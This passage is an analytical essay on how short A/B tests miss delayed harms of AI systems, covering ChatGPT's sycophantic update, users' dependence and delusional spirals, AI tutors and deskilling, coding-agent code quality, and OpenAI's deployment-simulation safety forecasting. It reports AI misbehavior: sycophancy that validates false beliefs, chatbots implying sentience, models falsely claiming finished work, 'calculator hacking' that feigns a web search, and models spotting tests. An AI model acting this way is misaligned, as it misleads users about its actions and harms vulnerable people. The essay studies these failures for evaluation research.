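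One possible reason so many people complained about HH is that a version can win a test even when many people dislike it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly with all three chatbots and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, while 45.4% preferred one of the others. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, so if only 1% of them disliked HH, 5 million people could have complained about it online.

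Users may also approve of answers that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did interactions in which users visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when the chatbot led users to act against their own values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Ratings can therefore expose harms that users notice, but a user who still believes a false claim has no reason to click thumbs-down.

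### Dependence and delusions

In March 2025, before HH existed, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. When OpenAI rolled back HH, it restored GG, a version that also dated from March. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in math, science and coding.

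The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Some people were absorbed in the conversations for hours, others for weeks or months. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because the reporters were looking for such cases and some of these people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate has no comparison group either.

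Chat logs give a better idea of how these conversations develop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had been harmed by using chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify the model for nine participants. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average was about 82, so a few very long conversations contained much of the material. The logs averaged more than 20,000 messages per person.

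Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. An A/B test that rewards usage could therefore favor a version that encourages such exchanges. But the researchers had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, and people who were already deeply involved may have raised these subjects themselves.

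A launch test could miss this harm for all three reasons. The harm often takes weeks to develop, it seems to affect a small share of users, and OpenAI was not looking for it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

### The OpenAI and MIT study

A month before it launched HH, OpenAI had evidence that its heaviest users were doing worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., March 2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal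 or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

In the revised analysis, neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, socialize less and depend on it more.

This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start helps, but someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to ChatGPT for hours. The study also had no group that went without the chatbot, so it couldn't compare using ChatGPT with not using it. Randomly assigning people different daily time limits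 would be a better test of whether heavy use is harmful.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), analyzed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. If 1% of users lost 20 points on a 100-point well-being scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.2 points.

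### Newer studies of chatbots and well-being

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. But with about 90 people in each group, a difference must be at least 0.4 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

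Larger trials have found smaller effects. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with other people, so a study that measured only social activity would have missed the effect.

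*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how long to test. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

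At the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from the cold versions' higher ratings. If both trends continued at the same rate, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions. A company that tested each version once would have overestimated the warm versions' advantage nearly threefold, but it would have picked the same winner as it would after four weeks of testing.

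Attachment, by contrast, increased. People became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. People assigned to the relationship-seeking versions also expressed more desire for future AI companionship. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, these versions had no such effect a month later.

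Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. But the relationship-seeking versions neither improved nor worsened emotional health, and the study was precise enough that an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. The study's four weeks may have been long enough for attachment to form but too short for it to affect someone's health.

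*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for an average of 12 months. People who kept using its chatbots intensively, for companionship, or to share personal matters had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The associations were small, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated. The study covers a more realistic period than the trials do, but it is much weaker evidence of cause.

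Some chatbots may help people with mental health problems. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. Results for one kind of chatbot may not apply to another.

### The case for counting return visits

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that OpenAI cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they accomplish what they came to do, and that less time spent is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggests that they found the product useful.

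Return visits do have advantages over ratings. People usually rate an answer before they have tried the advice, but by the next week they may know whether the code ran or the boss agreed to the raise. Return visits also cover people who never rate anything, and they show when users leave. Such departures accounted for much of the lost listening at Pandora. Return visits are also less likely than usage counts to rise because a product got worse, as happened at Bing when poor results led people to search more.

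But HH won on both preference and return visits. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people's desire for future companionship did not depend on the chatbot staying as enjoyable as it was at first, so people could return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because they are attached to it. Return visits are probably a better measure for coding, where users can check the result, than for personal advice, where they may never learn how a more candid answer would have affected them.

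In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward a person's goals. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode designed around those outcomes. They acknowledge that such evidence is sparse and noisy, and that it is hard to tell which response caused an outcome. These difficulties help explain why companies train on immediate ratings instead.

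Companies also have a financial reason to prefer return visits. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and said it might let volunteers try some models before release.

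GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October, OpenAI updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that this reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

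These results suggest that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy once it began measuring it. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the new launch process, since the model and its training also changed. They also cover only the chatbot's responses, so they don't show whether fewer users became dependent or delusional. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab helped compare the two models, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

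Replacing GPT-4o also upset people who had grown attached to it. Some said that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should give users at least several months to move to a new model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI could withdraw HH in a day because few people had had time to get attached to it, but it is harder to withdraw a model people have confided in for a year. By October, OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

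## AI assistance that raises output before it lowers skill or quality

A helpful chatbot can cause delayed harms other than emotional dependence. People who use AI to study or work may also learn less, lose skills, or produce work that is harder to build on. A trial that compares people with and without AI only while the AI is available will measure the help but may miss these harms.

One way to look for late harms is to take the assistance away from everyone, then compare the people who had used it with those who hadn't, much as Google showed both groups the same ads at the end of its experiments. Researchers have done this with students and, less rigorously, with doctors. In software, they have mostly tracked changes in the code rather than in the programmers' skills.

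### Math practice with and without GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The experiment ran in grades 9 to 11 during the 2023–24 school year, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*.

The experiment took place in class sessions where students reviewed math they had already covered. In each session, students first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions, written with teachers' help, to guide students without giving away the answer. A third group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI, notes or textbook.

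The table sets the average grade of the group without AI at 100.

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Both tutors would have looked effective if the trial had ended with the practice problems. On the exam, GPT Base lowered scores and GPT Tutor had almost no effect, even though it had more than doubled practice grades. Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them, while those with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves.

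The harm appeared in the same session as the help, so it wasn't late. Practice grades were the wrong outcome to measure, and a school that collected them for a whole year would still have preferred the AI groups. Asking students wouldn't have revealed the harm either, because those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less.

The experiment doesn't show whether the students caught up before their next test or fell further behind. The sessions covered only about 15% of the math curriculum at one school and used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students who copy its answers may not learn any more just because the answers are correct.

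### Trials of newer tutors

Results from newer tutors vary. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 math classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers in half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Math scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (P = 0.029).

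That P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is high partly because typical progress is slow, at only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year by the same conversion. An eight-week trial also can't show whether the gain lasts, and some of it could be a novelty effect.

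*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a longer trial, which ran over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in math used the practice site Khan Academy during their remedial sessions, along with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students gain from Khan Academy without AI.

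The likely reason is that students rarely used the tutor. Almost all (96%) tried it, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for keen students, but most students don't use it that way. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the effects of relying heavily on a tutor.

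*Making AI Tutoring Productive* randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in one Tennessee county to practice math on a platform called NUMI with or without AI support. Students with AI progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they got a higher share of them right. Which version looks better therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts questions attempted or measures accuracy, and neither measure shows how much students learned.

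These trials differ in country, tutor, how much students used it and what the comparison group did, so averaging their results would not help much in judging any particular tutor. The Turkish results suggest that a tutor does less harm if it makes students do the thinking. But GPT Tutor only avoided the loss, and Khanmigo's coaching seems to have added little, so withholding answers doesn't guarantee that students learn more.

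### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experienced professionals may lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a well-supported surrogate endpoint, since patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

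*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After the AI was introduced, the date of each examination determined whether it was on. The researchers compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations with the new system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

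| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower after the introduction than before it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A trial that began on the day the centers installed the AI would have covered only the last two rows. It would have found that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, though chance could explain the difference. But the rate with AI was also 3.1 points lower than the doctors' original rate without it. That difference could be chance too, so the study doesn't show that AI made the centers worse overall. It does give a reason to doubt the usual comparison between examinations with the AI on and off. If working with AI changes how doctors perform without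 it, examinations with the AI off no longer show how well they would have done if the centers had never installed it.

A combined analysis of 20 earlier randomized trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of that gap could have come from doctors doing worse when the AI was off.

### Why the before-and-after comparison may mislead

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed at the same time could have lowered detection. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may spend less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how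 long each examination took.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma, though differences they hadn't recorded could have affected the result.

Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The two centers with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which would happen to some extent if their early results were due to luck. Centers that went without AI throughout would have shown whether detection was falling anyway, but the study had none.

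The detection rate fell by a fifth within about three months, which is fast for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, an explanation Budzyń and colleagues consider plausible. The distinction matters because a doctor can start paying attention again the next day, but relearning a skill takes longer.

The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods. They found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after, too few to compare. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, is more optimistic about AI's lasting effect on doctors.

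A better trial would randomly assign some centers to start using AI immediately and others to start six months later. In the sixth month, all the centers would perform some examinations without AI. Waiting lists and holidays would affect both groups, so a difference between their unaided detection rates would be much better evidence that AI had changed the doctors' skill.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

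Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI that can change many files in response to a written request. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, using the configuration files that its users often save with their code. The study matched these with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor and followed both groups until August 2025.

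The analysis compares the change in a measure among projects that adopt Cursor with the change in similar projects over the same months. For example, if the measure rises 50% in the adopting projects and 6% in the others, the estimated effect is 1.50/1.06, or an increase of about 42%.

Projects sped up only briefly after adopting AI assistance. They made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) than expected in the first month and 14.5% more in the second. They also added several times as many lines of code at first. After two months, neither measure showed a significant gain.

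The drawbacks lasted throughout the six months that the researchers tracked after adoption. Warnings from a program that scans code for possible problems rose by 30% on average, and *cognitive complexity*, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Much of both increases came from projects having more code. After the researchers accounted for project size and development speed, the effect on warnings disappeared, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

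Evaluators who counted commits in a one-month trial would have concluded that Cursor made teams more than 50% faster. A six-month trial would have shown them that the gain faded, but if they still counted only commits, they would have missed the increase in code complexity.

The extra complexity could explain some of the slowdown, but in the study's model its effect is far too small to cancel the initial surge. Doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39%, so a 42% rise would reduce them by about 22%. (The paper's text gives 64.5% for a doubling, but the model's coefficient of −0.718 implies 39%, since 2^−0.718 is 0.61.)

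He and colleagues think that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The speed gain remained in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, so the fading average may combine people who kept benefiting with people who gave up. But developers may be more likely to keep using a tool that works well for them, so this doesn't show how Cursor would affect a team required to use it.

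### Newer coding agents

Coding agents can now write and submit whole changes with little supervision. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) uses the same method to study projects that adopted such agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. It separates 401 projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from 117 that had already used an AI code editor.

| Average change after adoption | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
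|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the first group, the gain in speed was still visible after six months, so the benefit doesn't always fade. Complexity also kept growing, from 21% above the expected level in the month of adoption to about 49% five months later. An evaluator who measured complexity only in the first month would have noticed the problem but underestimated its later size by more than half. The results for the second group are less reliable, partly because its complexity had begun to rise two months before it adopted the agents.

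How a team uses agents may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Complexity rose by 53% in projects with no saved instructions for AI tools and by 27% in projects that had them. Careful teams may be more likely to write instructions, and some teams may have written them only after adopting agents. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, a gap this large could also be due to chance.

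### Does the code cause trouble later?

Code complexity is itself a surrogate measure. It matters if it makes later changes slower or less reliable, and complexity scores designed for human readers may not predict which code an AI agent will have trouble with.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. If the rewritten code passed the existing tests, the agent then tried to solve a further problem in the same project, starting both from the rewritten code and from the original human code. Across four models and four sets of problems, agents did worse when starting from agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

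Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the failures better than standard measures of complexity, which generally did not explain them. A company that monitored only complexity scores could therefore miss the code most likely to cause failures.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on sequences of three tasks in 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once on the code that human developers had written for the earlier tasks and once on the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. Most coding benchmarks start every task from human code, so they don't measure this drop.

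Earlier mistakes were the main cause. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code was already failing tests from previous tasks when the next task began. When the code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved, agents did about as well on their own code as on human code (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better).

This conflicts somewhat with the results of Patel and colleagues, who found a disadvantage even when agents' code had passed its tests. The two studies used different models, and the projects in the second were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of code. Three tasks are also too few to show what happens after years of changes.

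Later models may be able to repair earlier models' code easily enough that a team could reasonably accept messy code now and clean it up later. So far, agents rarely make such repairs unasked. When they started from code that was failing earlier tests, only 1.9% of tasks ended with every test passing. But Pan and colleagues kept those tests hidden and did not ask the agents to fix old failures, so their study doesn't show how well agents could fix them if told what was wrong. Running all the old tests after every change, and giving the agent any that fail, would probably prevent much of the harm.

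### When losing a skill is an acceptable exchange

Losing a skill does little harm if a tool does the job better and is nearly always available. Few adults need to do long division on paper, because calculators are reliable and cheap.

For colonoscopy, suppose doctors detect adenomas in a share u of examinations before AI arrives. Once they are used to AI, they detect them in a share a with it and v without it. If the AI is unavailable for a fraction p of examinations, adopting it raises overall detection when

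(1 − p) × a + p × v > u

or, if a is greater than v, when p is less than (a − u)/(a − v).

In the Polish data, the detection rate was 28.4% before doctors adopted AI and 25.3% with AI afterward, so adoption would lower detection even if the AI were always available. But suppose AI really adds 8.1 percentage points to the doctors' original rate, bringing it to 36.5%, while their unaided rate still falls to 22.4%. Adoption would then raise detection and leave patients better off, despite the loss of unaided skill, as long as the AI was unavailable for less than 57% of examinations.

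The answer depends mostly on a − u, the difference between working with AI and never having had it. An ordinary trial measures a − v, the difference between doctors' work with AI and their current work without it. This difference is too large if doctors have become worse at working without AI. The trial may also measure a too early, while doctors still have all their old skill and can catch what the AI misses.

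Schools often assign practice problems to build skills that students can use without help. They don't need the answers, so higher practice grades can't make up for learning less. Students who never learn the basics may also be unable to check an AI's work later.

The calculation also gives every examination equal weight, which would be a mistake in jobs where the tool tends to fail when failure does the most harm. A pilot may rarely fly by hand, but one of those occasions could be an emergency that the autopilot can't handle. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot for this reason.

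Regular practice without the tool also has a downside. If the Polish centers switched off their AI for one examination in ten, their overall detection rate would be about 0.3 points lower than with AI always on, assuming the 2.9-point difference between AI on and AI off is accurate. But doctors would keep practicing, and the centers would find out whether their unaided detection was getting worse.

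## Testing AI models for rare and slow failures before release

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update only after users complained. In June 2026 the company described a way to preview a release by having the new model continue old conversations. This method can reveal failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch, but it is poorly suited to finding failures that take many messages or hours to develop.

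### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
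3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior, including types of forbidden content, such as hate, and types of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

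Tests that use real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests, and recognizing a test could change how the model behaves. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the usual test predicted 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, because none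 of the tested models misbehaved on the prompts for it, so the test could not detect a change.

The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast, which was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast rate p against the K cases they later found in N replies:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored lower than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (P = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It scored lower in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at those categories favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in each of them. Nobody knows before a release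 which rates will change.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change would have been 11.0. Chance can't explain the miss, because the simulation drew on roughly 200,000 conversations. At a rate of 35.2, it should have produced about 70 cases, but the forecast implies about three.

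To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the model's actual behavior had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. One suspected cause was that the researchers ran the model on different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this.

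Most forecasts were much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). However, the team improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results, so the forecasts for that model were not made entirely in advance.

OpenAI has since used the method for a real launch. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with the main GPT-5.6 model, which the company judged did not change the overall risk much. OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both would tend to cancel out. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then. A company that keeps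 improving its forecasting method may never build a long record for any one version.

### How rare a failure the audit can find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. That threshold depends on the size of the sample. They had about 700,000 real conversations to audit after release, and they assumed that the audit would recognize any behavior that occurred at least 10 times. They allowed for up to 10 new behaviors and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each:

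P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000) ≤ 0.05 / 10

A behavior meets this condition if it is expected to occur about 20 times in 700,000, a rate of roughly 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a bound about seven times lower because it covers only one behavior and assumes that evaluators would recognize a single case.

The threshold is inversely proportional to the sample size, so ten times as many conversations would lower it to 0.0003%. Before release, the researchers had only about 200,000 conversations from the previous model to replay. By the same calculation, they could be confident of finding a new behavior only if it appeared in at least about 1 in 10,000 replies.

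The audit found no new behavior in GPT-5.4. But a behavior just below the 0.003% threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times a day in a service that sends a billion replies a day. The audit may also miss behaviors that do appear in the sample. The only evidence that it would detect a new one is a retrospective check, which found calculator hacking, a relatively common behavior, in simulated replies from GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

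OpenAI acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. The company still uses red-teaming and other targeted tests to look for such failures.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

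### Why one reply reveals little about slow failures

Each replayed conversation tests only one reply from the new model. Suppose this model gradually draws some users into a delusion over 50 messages. In the simulation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the conversation may never have gone wrong. The simulation can show how the new model answers someone who is already delusional, but not whether it would have caused the delusion.

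Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of conversation and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But they were estimating how often a single reply breaks a rule and did not measure whether users became dependent or unwell, so their result is weak evidence about whether longer simulations help detect slow harms.

The simulation forecast that 10.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The gap could arise if such replies become more likely as a user spends longer with the new model, but a flaw in the simulation could also explain it.

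In other tests, extra turns mattered most for failures that build up. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested five models in simulated tasks and then raised the limit on the number of turns. The share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0% for instability over long tasks, but only from 30.9% to 35.5% for 14 other kinds of risk combined.

A single turn can cover much more when the model is a coding agent, which may take hundreds of actions before it reports back. Those actions need files and online services to act on, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A third model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. When the second model had access to the original session, the code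 and past responses, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If a failure is too rare to appear in a test, evaluators may still be able to estimate how often it will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one in 1 of 1,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, p, and convert it to a score:

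s = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ b − a × s

The worst of n queries should score around the level that a share of 1/n exceeds. Substituting 1/n for the share gives

s(n) ≈ (log n + b) / a

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n.

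Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst query has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance. The exponent has halved, from −4 to −2, while the queries became ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 10 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 3. Yet someone who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would have about a 98% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

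Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

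Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers looked for useful instructions in the model's actual answers. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The method assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test, so it doesn't account for users who find a new kind of attack. Evaluators also have to know which behavior to look for. The longest extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000, far less than the jump from a few thousand test queries to billions in use.

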